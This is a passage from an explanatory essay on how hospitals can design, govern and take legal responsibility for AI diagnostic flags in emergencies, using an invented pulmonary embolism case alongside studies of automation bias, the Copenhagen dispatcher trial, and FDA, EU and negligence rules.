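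Either way, the clinician should ask the patient's surrogate what she would want, not what he wants. His answer is then more likely to reveal something about her, and he isn't left feeling that he chose whether she lived. The clinician should also tell him that she may die, that the drug is dangerous and that the diagnosis is unconfirmed.

If the chance of a clot is 80%, each minute spent trying to reach him before treatment leads to an average of 0.32 more deaths per 100 patients. A colleague can avoid this delay by talking to him while staff prepare the drug.

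### The conversation afterwards

The conversation is hardest if the flag was wrong. Suppose a scan taken after the patient was given the drug shows pneumonia and no clot, she recovers, and two days later the doctor sits down with her and her husband.

"When you came in, your blood pressure was so low that I thought you might die," the doctor says. "Our computer system flagged a clot in your lungs. It's right about four times in five, but it doesn't give reasons. I gave you a drug to dissolve the clot before we scanned you, because if you had one, waiting was more dangerous than the drug. The scan showed no clot, and you turned out to have pneumonia."

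She asks whether the drug harmed her. The doctor says, "It caused the bruising on your arms. It could have caused much worse bleeding, and it did you no good. I'm sorry." When she asks why the computer suspected a clot, the doctor says, "I don't know, and anything I told you would be a guess. I've reported it to the person here who checks the system, and I can give you her name." Her husband asks whether the doctor would do the same again. The doctor says, "Yes, I would if I knew only what I knew then."

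The doctor should mention the system just as plainly if the scan confirms a clot. If doctors mention the system only after mistakes, it becomes an excuse, and patients whose treatment went well never learn that it played a part. The ICO suggests that people who don't want to follow a system's reasoning may still want to know how someone checked that it was safe, so the doctor could offer the patient the hospital's test results. She may remember little of a conversation so soon after being in shock, which is a reason to write it down for her and offer to repeat it, whether or not the law gives her a right to an explanation.

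She might also say she would rather have waited for the scan, even at a higher risk of dying. The doctor can record that, so the team will know what she would choose if she ever comes back in the same condition.

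## Designing what the system shows and when

A hospital decides months in advance what its AI system will display, in what order, and when. These choices can matter as much as the system's accuracy, because clinicians use advice differently when they have little time.

### Using advice under time pressure

Time pressure makes doctors' judgement worse. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors answered 73.2% of obstetrics and gynaecology questions correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one. The accuracy of language models fell less, from 76.9% to 67.5%. AI advice may therefore help clinicians most when they have the least time to check it.

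*Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* found that the way a case was framed affected whether emergency physicians thought of a particular diagnosis, while time pressure had no clear effect. A flag that names a clot also frames the case, so it may mislead even a clinician who isn't rushed.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few experiments on AI advice with clinicians who treat emergencies. The researchers recruited 35 trauma clinicians and analysed the decisions of 34. Each clinician heard 12 spoken reports about injured children, averaging about 90 seconds, and had until 30 seconds after each one ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Some reports came with no help, some with a display that collected the important findings as the speaker mentioned them, and half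 with this display plus recommendations at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no help (interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone made no clear difference (odds ratio 1.26, interval 0.79 to 1.98), though the two displays didn't clearly differ. Neither display slowed the clinicians down.

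However, in 103 of the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, the clinician answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In the other 203, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 15 times and kept a wrong answer 51 times.

The recommendations may also have helped less than the odds ratio suggests. Clinicians who settled on an answer before the report ended were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in the cases with information alone, although the two displays were identical up to that point. Wrong answers that clinicians corrected after seeing the recommendation no longer counted as early answers, which explains some of this gap but probably not all of it.

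Showing the advice earlier would stop clinicians from missing it, but could make them follow it too readily. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked members of the public to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by solving logic puzzles. Some saw the AI's advice with the puzzle, and others only after giving their own answer. The table shows the results under time pressure.

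| | Advice first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 41 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accuracy score | 74% | 76% |
| Faulty advice followed | 59% | 44% |

People under time pressure who got no advice scored 51%, so both arrangements helped. Without time pressure, the order made no clear difference to speed, accuracy or how often people followed faulty advice.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it does not flag, without enough checking. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured it in 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. Half the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI made the experts more accurate on average, but in about 7% of assessments they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. This happened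 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, though this comparison is based on only 38 mistakes.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) also found that pathology experts depended more on AI advice under time pressure, and that it mattered less to them whether the advice was close to their own estimate. But in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, a non-medical experiment, greater time pressure did not make people accept more of the system's errors. Time pressure seems to increase reliance on AI more consistently than it increases mistakes.

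Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

Doctors make some of the same mistakes without AI, so counting every time they agree with a wrong suggestion overstates the AI's influence. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave a matching diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. Physicians who couldn't see the suggestion did so in 19 of 47, and the difference could be due to chance.

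Some bad AI advice is easy to spot. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 physicians treat a mannequin in a simulated ward, without time pressure. When the AI recommended an unsafe dose, the physicians stopped it or asked for a senior opinion 92% of the time. But those doses were extreme, and a wrong diagnosis of embolism in a breathless patient can look reasonable.

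### The Copenhagen trial

An accurate alert can also fail because people don't act on it. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that analyzed emergency calls in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019. Each second, it estimated the probability that the caller was describing a cardiac arrest. When the estimate passed a threshold, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The alert gave neither reasons nor a probability.

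The analysis covered 654 calls about confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes to do so in both groups, although the model was about 20 seconds faster. Larsen and colleagues attributed 2.3 of the 5.5 percentage points of survival lost each minute to the wait for chest compressions. At that rate, starting compressions 20 seconds sooner would save about 8 more patients in 1,000.

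*To explain or not to explain* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include two of the trial's researchers, suggests that dispatchers didn't trust the system because it raised many false alarms and gave no explanation or level of confidence. Without either, dispatchers could only obey the alert or ignore it. One remedy the paper discusses is to highlight the caller's words that triggered the alert. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* also uses the tool as an example of missing explanations. Blomberg and colleagues emphasise training and say that, in hindsight, they should have given the dispatchers more of it.

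The false alarms alone might explain the result. About 82% of the alerts were wrong, compared with 44% of the dispatchers' own suspicions of cardiac arrest. The workflow may have contributed too. According to Amann and colleagues, the protocol required dispatchers to respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, which could easily use up a 20-second lead.

There was also little room for improvement. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a 10-point rise in recognition, but dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. No dispatchers received alerts with reasons, so the trial can't show whether reasons would have helped.

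If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances at the highest priority. That is a 2.7% increase in such dispatches, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. An ambulance service can decide in advance whether the extra dispatches are worthwhile, instead of leaving each dispatcher to judge during a call. A hospital can do the same for flags whose only effect is to call in the CT team.

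### Showing a probability or a verdict

A diagnosis such as "probable embolism" is quick to read, and clinicians may make better use of a single clear recommendation than of a list. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases with advice in one of three forms. An expert panel had rated every possible treatment.

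| Advice | Optimal treatment chosen | Expected if physicians always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | – |

No form of advice was clearly better than none, but physicians did better with one recommendation than with a list of treatments to avoid. When the recommendation was poor, they often improved it by choosing a slightly different amount of fluid or drug. A wrong diagnosis is harder to correct with a small adjustment, because a bleed and a clot are different conditions.

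Showing doctors a list of possible diagnoses can also mislead them. In *AISIM*, radiologists and general practitioners saw an AI system's top three diagnoses. Even when all three were wrong, the odds that doctors would follow the AI were 3.8 times as high as without the tool.

The reason to show a probability is that the right treatment depends on it. In the invented case, the clinician should give the drug at once if the chance of a clot is 80% and scan first if it is 30%, but "probable embolism" might describe both. Vague risk levels have the same problem. Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed a doctor who said of a "medium risk" label, "is it recommended, or is it not?" In their survey of 19 physicians, 17 wanted a recommended treatment and 15 wanted a probability.

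The best display for the invented patient probably combines the two by showing the 80% beside the hospital's threshold for treating before a scan. The clinician can then see which action the figure supports and by how much. The system shouldn't simply tell the clinician to give the drug, because it may not have information about black stools or a recent fall. Some clinicians would also resist such an instruction. In *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024), Clark, Wragg and colleagues interviewed seven intensive-care doctors and nurses, who preferred "options available to you" to "you should do this". The sepsis experiment suggests, however, that what clinicians prefer may not be what helps them decide best.

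### Declining to assess unfamiliar patients

Amann and colleagues recommend that if the Copenhagen developers can't ensure that the model works for every dialect, it should at least detect an unfamiliar one, alert the dispatcher and make no prediction. The argument is strongest for systems that don't explain their predictions, because the user has no other way to notice that the system can't handle the input reliably.

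A system that can withhold an estimate may do so for the patients who most need help, and staff may mistake a missing flag for good news. The display should therefore show why there is no estimate, for example "No estimate: blood count missing", and the alarm for low blood pressure should sound whether or not there is an estimate.

Refusing to show any output also wastes information if the problem affects only one use of it. Suppose the hospital has tested the system on patients in shock, but not on pregnant ones. If a pregnant patient arrives in shock, the system could still call the CT team and display "Not tested in pregnancy: do not use to treat before a scan".

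### Giving one reason at once and the rest later

The clinicians interviewed by Clark and colleagues wanted a basic summary first, with the option to click for more detail. No consultants took part, and these more senior doctors might have asked for something else. Still, showing the summary first suits an emergency, because clinicians can read the longer explanation later.

The hospital still has to choose which reason to show first. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013; first published in 1995) describes a method for choosing what to display to engineers at NASA's Mission Control, who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines on crowded screens. If something went wrong while an engine was firing, letting it run could destroy the Shuttle, but stopping it early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean.

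The computer already has the data, so displaying it seems free, but reading it takes time. Horvitz and Barry therefore compare the action the user would take after reading an item with the action the user would take without it:

value of showing an item = *E*(action with the item, after reading it) − *E*(action without the item)

*E* is the expected utility of the action, calculated from all the information the computer has, including data it doesn't display. Showing an item that wouldn't change the action has negative value, because reading it takes time and brings no benefit.

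Suppose the invented patient's record contains a blood result that suggests internal bleeding. Given that result, her chance of a clot is only 20%, and the clot-dissolving drug would kill 30 of every 100 such patients without a clot. A clinician who doesn't see the result gives the drug at once, and 68% of such patients survive, compared with 89.6% when the clinician sees it and does the perfect half-hour scan first. Reading the result takes 10 seconds, and that delay loses about 0.01 lives per 100 patients, so the display should include it.

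By contrast, suppose her chance of a clot is 80% and the system could show a chart of ten influential inputs, none of which would change her treatment. If the chart takes a minute to read, showing it before treatment leads to 0.32 more deaths per 100 patients, so it belongs on a later screen.

An early version of the NASA software expanded the panel for an engine that seemed to be failing and kept the other panels small. Each panel stayed in the same part of the screen, so engineers knew where to look. They could still call up any other data. The prototype of a later version used the calculation to highlight critical readings in colour.

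Inexperienced users may need different information. Horvitz and Barry asked expert trainers to model what trainees believed about the engines. The trainers did this by removing from the expert model the distinctions that trainees wouldn't know. A hospital could likewise add "possible bleeding" beside the blood result for a junior doctor, who might not realise what the number meant.

The method relies on the computer's model being right. If the system has wrongly learned that a patient's asthma is reassuring, it may calculate that the asthma isn't worth showing, and so hide the fact that would have alerted the doctor to the mistake. Horvitz and Barry acknowledge that such models can be incomplete. The hospital should require some items on every first screen, such as signs of bleeding and missing tests, whatever value the system calculates for them.

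### Starting treatment and tests together

A display can also save time by prompting several people to act at once. Suppose the clinician spends 3 minutes examining the hypothetical patient and 5 minutes on an ultrasound before requesting the half-hour scan. If preparing the drug then takes another 5 minutes, a patient with a clot gets it 43 minutes after the flag. If the CT team starts immediately and other staff do the rest during that half hour, she gets it after 30 minutes. When the chance of a clot is 30%, getting the drug 13 minutes sooner saves about 1.6 lives per 100 patients.

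Some of this work will turn out to be unnecessary. A patient flagged in error could occupy the scanner while a stroke patient waits, and the hospital may have to throw away a prepared dose. Preparing the drug could also make staff more inclined to give it. The hospital can reduce that risk by requiring separate orders to prepare the drug and to give it.

A patient who is treated before a test still needs the test. If the clinician gives the invented patient the drug at an 80% chance of a clot, there is a 20% chance that something else is wrong with her, and she needs the scan to help find it. The order of treatment and testing can also affect the test results. Doctors who suspect sepsis take blood samples just before starting antibiotics if this causes no serious delay, because antibiotics can stop bacteria in the samples from growing. A display that prompts both actions should put the blood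 samples first.

### Choosing the next test

Some AI systems, such as Microsoft's MAI-DxO, choose tests one at a time, which could help a clinician decide what to do while waiting for a scanner. When Microsoft introduced MAI-DxO in 2025, the system tracked the dollar cost of its tests but didn't account for the time they took.

Leaving out the harm of delay matters little for a patient who can come back next week. But in the invented case, a system that considered only money might begin with a cheap blood test that takes an hour. At a 30% chance of a clot, delaying treatment for that hour would lead to 7.2 more deaths per 100 patients. The older Protos program did include a penalty for delay, but used it to decide how long to keep calculating, not which test to order.

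A system that also accounted for time would weigh each test's benefit against how long it takes. At a 30% chance of a clot, it would recommend the 5-minute ultrasound before the half-hour scan, because the ultrasound alone saves almost as many lives as the scan alone.

The gain per minute is only a rough guide, because a quick test is useless if no result would change the treatment. The system also needs to include immediate treatment among its options. If it could only recommend tests, it would recommend one even at an 80% chance of a clot, when delaying the drug for the ultrasound lowers survival.

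The most useful next test may check for something other than the suspected disease. Asking the husband about black stools takes seconds and could change the treatment, but a system trained only on scans and laboratory results wouldn't suggest it.

### Asking for the clinician's view first

If clinicians record their own view before seeing the flag, they may be less likely to follow it blindly. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026) cites research in which people relied more on AI when they'd had little time to look at the case first. These records also let the hospital measure how often the system is right when clinicians disagree with it.

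In the logic-puzzle experiment, answering before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer. If the chance of a clot is 80%, a 14-second delay would lead to less than 0.1 extra deaths per 100 patients in the invented patient's group. In cardiac arrest, the same delay before chest compressions would lead to about 0.5 extra deaths per 100 patients, at Larsen's rate for compressions. Answering first is therefore acceptable for many patients in shock, but an alert for cardiac arrest should appear at once.

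Answering before seeing the AI's advice may help some clinicians more than others. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues split participants into those who often followed faulty advice and those who seldom did. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who often followed it scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. Those who seldom did scored about the same either way and were faster when they saw the advice first. A hospital could use practice cases to find out which clinicians benefit from answering first, though nobody has shown that this works with emergency doctors.

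Some clinicians will have made up their minds before the system prompts them for an answer. In the trauma experiment, clinicians gave about half of their first answers before hearing the examination findings. If the system records an early guess, it should let the clinician change it easily, so that nobody feels bound to defend it.

### A screen sequence for the invented patient

These choices can form one sequence. Its times and wording are invented, and it assumes that the hospital has tested the system on patients in shock.

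| Time | Screen | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Blood pressure 80. Doctor needed now." | A nurse calls the doctor, and the system alerts the CT team |
| 30 seconds | "Your first thought: clot, bleeding, infection, heart, other or unsure?" | The doctor looks at the patient and taps an answer, or ignores the question, which disappears after 15 seconds |
| 45 seconds | "Lung clot: 80%. About 4 in 5 such flags are right in patients in shock here. Blood count missing. Based mainly on blood pressure and heart rate: recheck both." | A nurse repeats the readings |
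| 1 minute | "Prepare clot-dissolving drug. Do not give yet. Check for bleeding." | One nurse prepares the drug. The doctor examines the patient, asks her husband about bleeding, starts heparin if there is no sign of it, and does an ultrasound |
| 6 minutes | "Drug ready. Scan result expected in 24 minutes. Treat before the scan if the chance of a clot is above 42%." | The doctor decides |
| Once she is stable | Full list of inputs, similar past cases and the hospital's test results | The team reviews the flag |

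At six minutes, the threshold has risen from 37% to 42% because the scan result is now only 24 minutes away. It keeps rising, to 64% with 10 minutes left and 80% with about 4 minutes left, so if preparing the drug takes unexpectedly long, the doctor should wait for the scan. A display that still showed 37% would recommend the drug too often.

The ultrasound no longer delays treatment, because the doctor does it while the nurse prepares the drug. If it is positive, the chance of a clot rises from 80% to 91%, and the doctor should give the drug. If it is negative, the chance falls to 38%, just below the threshold, and the doctor should wait for the scan. A small error in the invented figures would reverse the decision to wait.

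Evidence of bleeding would matter more. If the drug would kill 30 of every 100 patients without a clot, the threshold at six minutes would be 76%. The husband's mention of black stools should also lower the estimated chance of a clot. The screen therefore needs a button for reporting possible bleeding that removes the prompt to treat until the doctor has reassessed the patient.

### How the sequence could fail

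The sequence is meant to manage haste but might cause it. Both the pathology and the logic-puzzle experiments put people under pressure with on-screen countdowns. The display should show when the scan result is expected, without flashing numbers or a clock that turns red.

The doctor might also never look at the screen. Trauma leaders often stand at the foot of the bed and listen to reports, so a nurse may need to read the important line aloud. Even then, the doctor may already have decided, like the clinicians who moved on before the recommendation appeared.

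If the hospital runs the system on everyone who is short of breath, about two in three flags will be wrong, and the CT team may learn to ignore them. Restricting the automatic call to patients in shock would avoid many false alarms. The hospital should then count how often the team responds, since the Copenhagen model's accuracy did not ensure that dispatchers acted on it.

Asking for the doctor's first thought could narrow the search for a diagnosis. One doctor interviewed by Clark and colleagues worried about being shown three options when the right one was a fourth. An "other" option helps only if the doctor stops to consider it.

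The system might not be running. The Copenhagen model processed only 75% of emergency calls during the trial because its servers were too small and sometimes failed. If the hospital's system fails without warning, staff could think a blank screen means it found nothing wrong. A separate monitor should therefore display "AI system not running", and staff should practise working without the system.

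Before using the sequence on patients, the hospital could rehearse it with a mannequin, as Festor and colleagues did, but with realistic time limits. Some of the flags should be plausible but wrong, such as one naming a clot in a patient with a bleeding ulcer. The hospital can then measure how long staff take to give the drug when it is needed, and how often they give it to a simulated patient who is bleeding.

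## Assigning responsibility and keeping the record

American law links the need for an explanation to the time a clinician has to read it. In 2016, Congress exempted some *decision-support software*, which gives clinicians information or advice about patients, from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must let a clinician check the basis of its advice. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption.

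### When American law treats software as a device

Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns from monitoring devices.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
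4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA says software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails the fourth criterion because the professional probably won't have enough time for the review. It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. Its examples of regulated software include any program that detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and raises an alarm.

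The invented system's embolism flag is very similar, so the system would almost certainly count as a device. Adding a full explanation wouldn't change that. Even a simple scoring rule can be a device if the decision is urgent. One of the FDA's examples is software that applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke to indicate whether to start a particular drug.

How the FDA treats a program can also depend on how soon the predicted event would happen. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It does intend to regulate a program that uses the same inputs to predict such an event in the next 24 hours.

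That example fits poorly with the FDA's reasoning, because 24 hours is plenty of time to read an explanation. A better justification might be that doctors have less time to notice and correct a mistaken prediction about the next day. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical, so a developer whose software predicts events over three days, for instance, can't be sure whether it qualifies.

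The FDA's 2022 guidance also kept urgent software under regulation, but under the third criterion. Critics objected that the statute doesn't mention time in that criterion. In January 2026 the FDA moved the limit to the fourth criterion, which Covington says leaves the overall approach unchanged. The FDA will also now tolerate software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. The software must still meet the other criteria, so this change doesn't help the invented system.

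Software that counts as a medical device is still allowed to give unexplained output. The manufacturer usually needs the FDA's permission before selling it. For most AI devices, the manufacturer has to show that the product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The riskiest devices need much fuller evidence. The manufacturer also has to run a quality-control system, label the product accurately and report deaths and serious injuries. Many neural networks that nobody can follow have met all these requirements.

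The rules cover fewer systems than this suggests. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that hospitals often build their own risk scores for emergency departments, and that these scores are often unregulated. Epic's original sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. A hospital therefore can't assume that someone else has checked a system just because other hospitals use it.

### The European rules in late 2026

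The European Union's AI Act puts stricter duties on AI systems that it classes as *high-risk*. An AI medical device is high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing says in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that the vast majority of AI medical devices meet this condition.

Manufacturers of high-risk systems will have to state the systems' accuracy and limits and make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under the Act's human-oversight rules, the person overseeing the system must be able to disregard or override its output or stop it, and must be aware of automation bias. Hospitals will have to monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't expressly require a reason for every output, but how much explanation a doctor needs to "interpret"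 one is open to legal argument.

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. A system already on sale by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Meanwhile, the older law on medical devices still requires evidence of safety and performance.

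The duties may also be reduced before they take effect. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which of them it will limit because device law already gives equal protection. The European Parliament's health committee wants to go further. On 3 December 2026, it voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to remove requirements that appear in both the AI Act and device law and have the Commission write separate rules for AI devices, according to the news site Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. Hospitals would still have rules on documentation and human oversight. The full Parliament expects to vote in mid-December, and negotiations with the member states' governments would follow.

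TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned on the day of the committee's vote that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from independent testing, but patient campaigners have made a similar objection. In March, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) criticised an earlier plan that would have left medical AI labelled "high-risk" without meaningful high-risk obligations. The legislators dropped that plan in May.

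### The patient's right to an explanation

The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but only for systems on a separate list of high-risk uses. That list covers emergency call sorting and emergency patient triage, so it would include software like the Copenhagen cardiac arrest model, but it doesn't cover diagnostic devices in general. The invented system both names a disease and summons a CT team, so lawyers could disagree about whether it counts as triage.

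The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision that significantly affects them. This right mainly covers decisions made without real human involvement, so it applies less strongly when a clinician formally makes the decision.

A patient may still have the right even if a doctor signs off on the decision. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend. If a hospital's doctors gave the clot-dissolving drug after every flag without checking anything else, a patient could argue that the flag was also an automated decision. The doctor in the invented case examines the patient, asks about bleeding and does an ultrasound, so the patient would probably lose.

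Oddly, the more carefully a doctor checks the flag, the weaker the patient's right to learn how the system produced it. But the patient can still ask for her medical record, which should show what the doctor knew and why the doctor acted.

### What negligence law requires in an emergency

A patient who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the doctor's care was unreasonable and harmed her. A wrong diagnosis alone isn't enough. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains that in England a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did and that opinion has a logical basis. The experts who hold the opinion must have weighed the risks and benefits.

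Courts make allowances for emergencies. An English appeal judge said in the 1980s that if a doctor has to do too many things at once, a court should not lightly treat one mistake as negligence. Texas goes further and generally requires patients to prove "wilful and wanton" negligence in emergency care, which is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. These allowances protect the treating doctor more than the hospital.

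The invented patient's doctor could face four situations.

| Situation | What happens | What a court would need to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Followed and wrong | The doctor gives the drug before a scan. She has no clot and dies of bleeding. | Whether a reasonable doctor would have treated before the scan, and whether this one checked for bleeding |
| Followed and right | The drug dissolves a clot and she recovers. | Usually nothing, because she has no injury to sue for |
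| Overridden and wrong | The doctor treats an infection instead. She dies of a clot. | Whether the doctor had a good medical reason to dismiss the flag |
| Delayed for a test | The doctor orders a scan first. She has a clot and dies after getting the drug late. | Whether the wait was reasonable, and whether she would have lived without it |

A doctor who follows a correct AI flag may still have been careless. If the doctor gave the drug without asking about bleeding and the patient recovered, no lawsuit would reveal the mistake. Only the hospital's own review can catch it, and without that review the doctor might do the same to the next patient.

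### Why a lawsuit over delay is harder to win

English courts require proof that the doctor's mistake more likely than not caused the harm. The invented survival figures in the table show how this requirement affects the doctor's choice, assuming that neither the drug nor the delay saves anyone who would otherwise have died.

| Decision, if wrong | Deaths per 100 patients | Deaths per 100 with the better choice | Share of deaths caused by the decision |
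|---|---|---|---|
| Drug given, no clot | 12 | 5 | 7 of 12, or 58% |
| Drug delayed by half an hour, clot | 32 | 20 | 12 of 32, or 38% |
| Drug never given, clot | 65 | 20 | 45 of 65, or 69% |

On these figures alone, the family of a patient killed by the drug could prove that it caused her death. If a patient died after a half-hour delay, her family could not prove that the delay caused her death, even if it was negligent, because she would probably have died anyway. A delay would have to last more than 50 minutes to more than double the death rate and so be the more likely cause.

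Berz discusses a case in which an English court considered a doubling of risk as a substitute for direct proof, and stresses how reluctant judges are to rely on group statistics. Evidence about the particular patient could change the answer and would probably widen the gap, since a scan can show a fatal brain bleed but not whether treatment 30 minutes earlier would have worked. Some American states instead compensate families for the lost chance of survival, which makes it easier to sue over delay.

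A doctor worried about being sued would therefore have a reason to scan first. When the chance of a clot is 80%, scanning first leads to about 8 more deaths per 100 patients than treating first. The hospital can reduce the pressure to scan by writing down in advance when doctors should treat before a scan, and why. One hospital's rule doesn't prove that a responsible body of doctors agrees with it, so the rule would carry more weight if a professional society had endorsed it.

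### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Juries decide many American malpractice cases, and their reactions may differ from what legal doctrine suggests. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice.

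Jurors judged doctors more leniently for accepting an AI's recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it. They showed no similar leniency to doctors who rejected an unusual recommendation and gave standard care. Giving a clot-dissolving drug before a scan is fairly unusual, so a doctor who ignored the AI's flag and followed normal practice couldn't count on leniency from a jury.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found a stronger effect in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a patient's brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with about 73% when an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When jurors also learned how often the AI raised false alarms, the figure fell to about 49%. In a similar case about a missed cancer, this information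 made no clear difference.

Jurors in both experiments read short descriptions and answered without hearing witnesses or debating with other jurors. Neither experiment included a doctor who delayed treatment to do a test. Still, the second experiment suggests that a hospital's figures on false alarms can protect its doctors as well as its patients. Without those figures, a jury may assume that a computer that was right this time is usually right.

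### When a doctor may, must or must not rely on AI

Berz argues that doctors aren't obliged to use or follow a system just because it is more accurate. They may rely on a system that regulators have approved, for its intended uses, while still exercising clinical judgement. Patients should know when the system plays a meaningful part in their care.

Doctors have a duty to *use* a system only if a body such as NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, has also endorsed it, and they have enough information about its scope, data and limits. A duty to *follow* a particular output also requires that the doctor can understand in clinical terms why the system produced it. Even then, a doctor can depart from the advice for a good reason, such as the patient being unlike those the system was built for, but not because of mere unease.

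A doctor must not blindly follow an AI output that contradicts the clinical signs or has no intelligible rationale. Berz adds that when a patient's life is at stake, the lack of a rationale may oblige the doctor to investigate further, perhaps with conventional tests.

On this view, the invented patient's doctor has no legal duty to follow the flag. It is less clear whether the doctor may follow it before the scan, because Berz doesn't set a separate standard for emergencies. If the duty to investigate further required the CT scan, it would lead to more deaths at an 80% chance of a clot. In the minutes it takes to prepare the drug, the doctor can examine the patient, ask a few questions about bleeding and do a bedside ultrasound. These are conventional checks, so a court could reasonably accept them as enough when waiting longer is dangerous.

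Berz's requirement for an understandable output is harder to defend. She suggests that heat maps and lists of influential inputs could meet it, but those can look sensible when the model is wrong. Suppose a system gives no reasons, but the hospital has found it right in 60% of cases where doctors disagreed with it. That is high enough to justify treating before the scan, so the patient would be better off if the doctor followed the system's flag. Yet on Berz's account the doctor could lawfully ignore the flag because it came without reasons.

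Berz argues in her defence that averages can hide harm to minorities and people with rare conditions, and that a court has to judge the care of one patient. The hospital can partly answer this with separate figures for each group, but some groups will be too small to measure, and for those her caution seems right.

### Dividing the duties

It would be unfair to expect a doctor with six minutes to find a flaw that a company and a hospital missed in a year of testing. Berz would move part of the burden of justifying AI from individual clinicians to those who design, approve and endorse it. It makes sense to give each duty to whoever can best control the risk.

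| | Before the emergency | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | States what the system is for, what data it uses and where it performs badly | Makes the software show missing data and log every output | Investigates errors and warns every hospital that uses the system |
| Hospital | Tests the system on its own patients, sets the treatment threshold and trains staff | Keeps the scanner team and a senior doctor available | Keeps the logs, reviews decisions and pauses the system if necessary |
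| Clinician | Learns the test results and the system's limits | Examines the patient, checks for bleeding and decides | Records the reasons and tells the patient |

Suppose the invented patient dies of bleeding after the drug. If the developer knew that the system did badly without a blood count and didn't tell the hospital, the developer should be held responsible. If the hospital never tested the system on patients in shock, the 80% figure had no basis and the hospital is at fault. If the husband mentioned black stools and the doctor gave the drug without reassessing the patient, the doctor is at fault. More than one of them can be responsible, and the hospital will often have to pay for the mistakes of doctors it employs.

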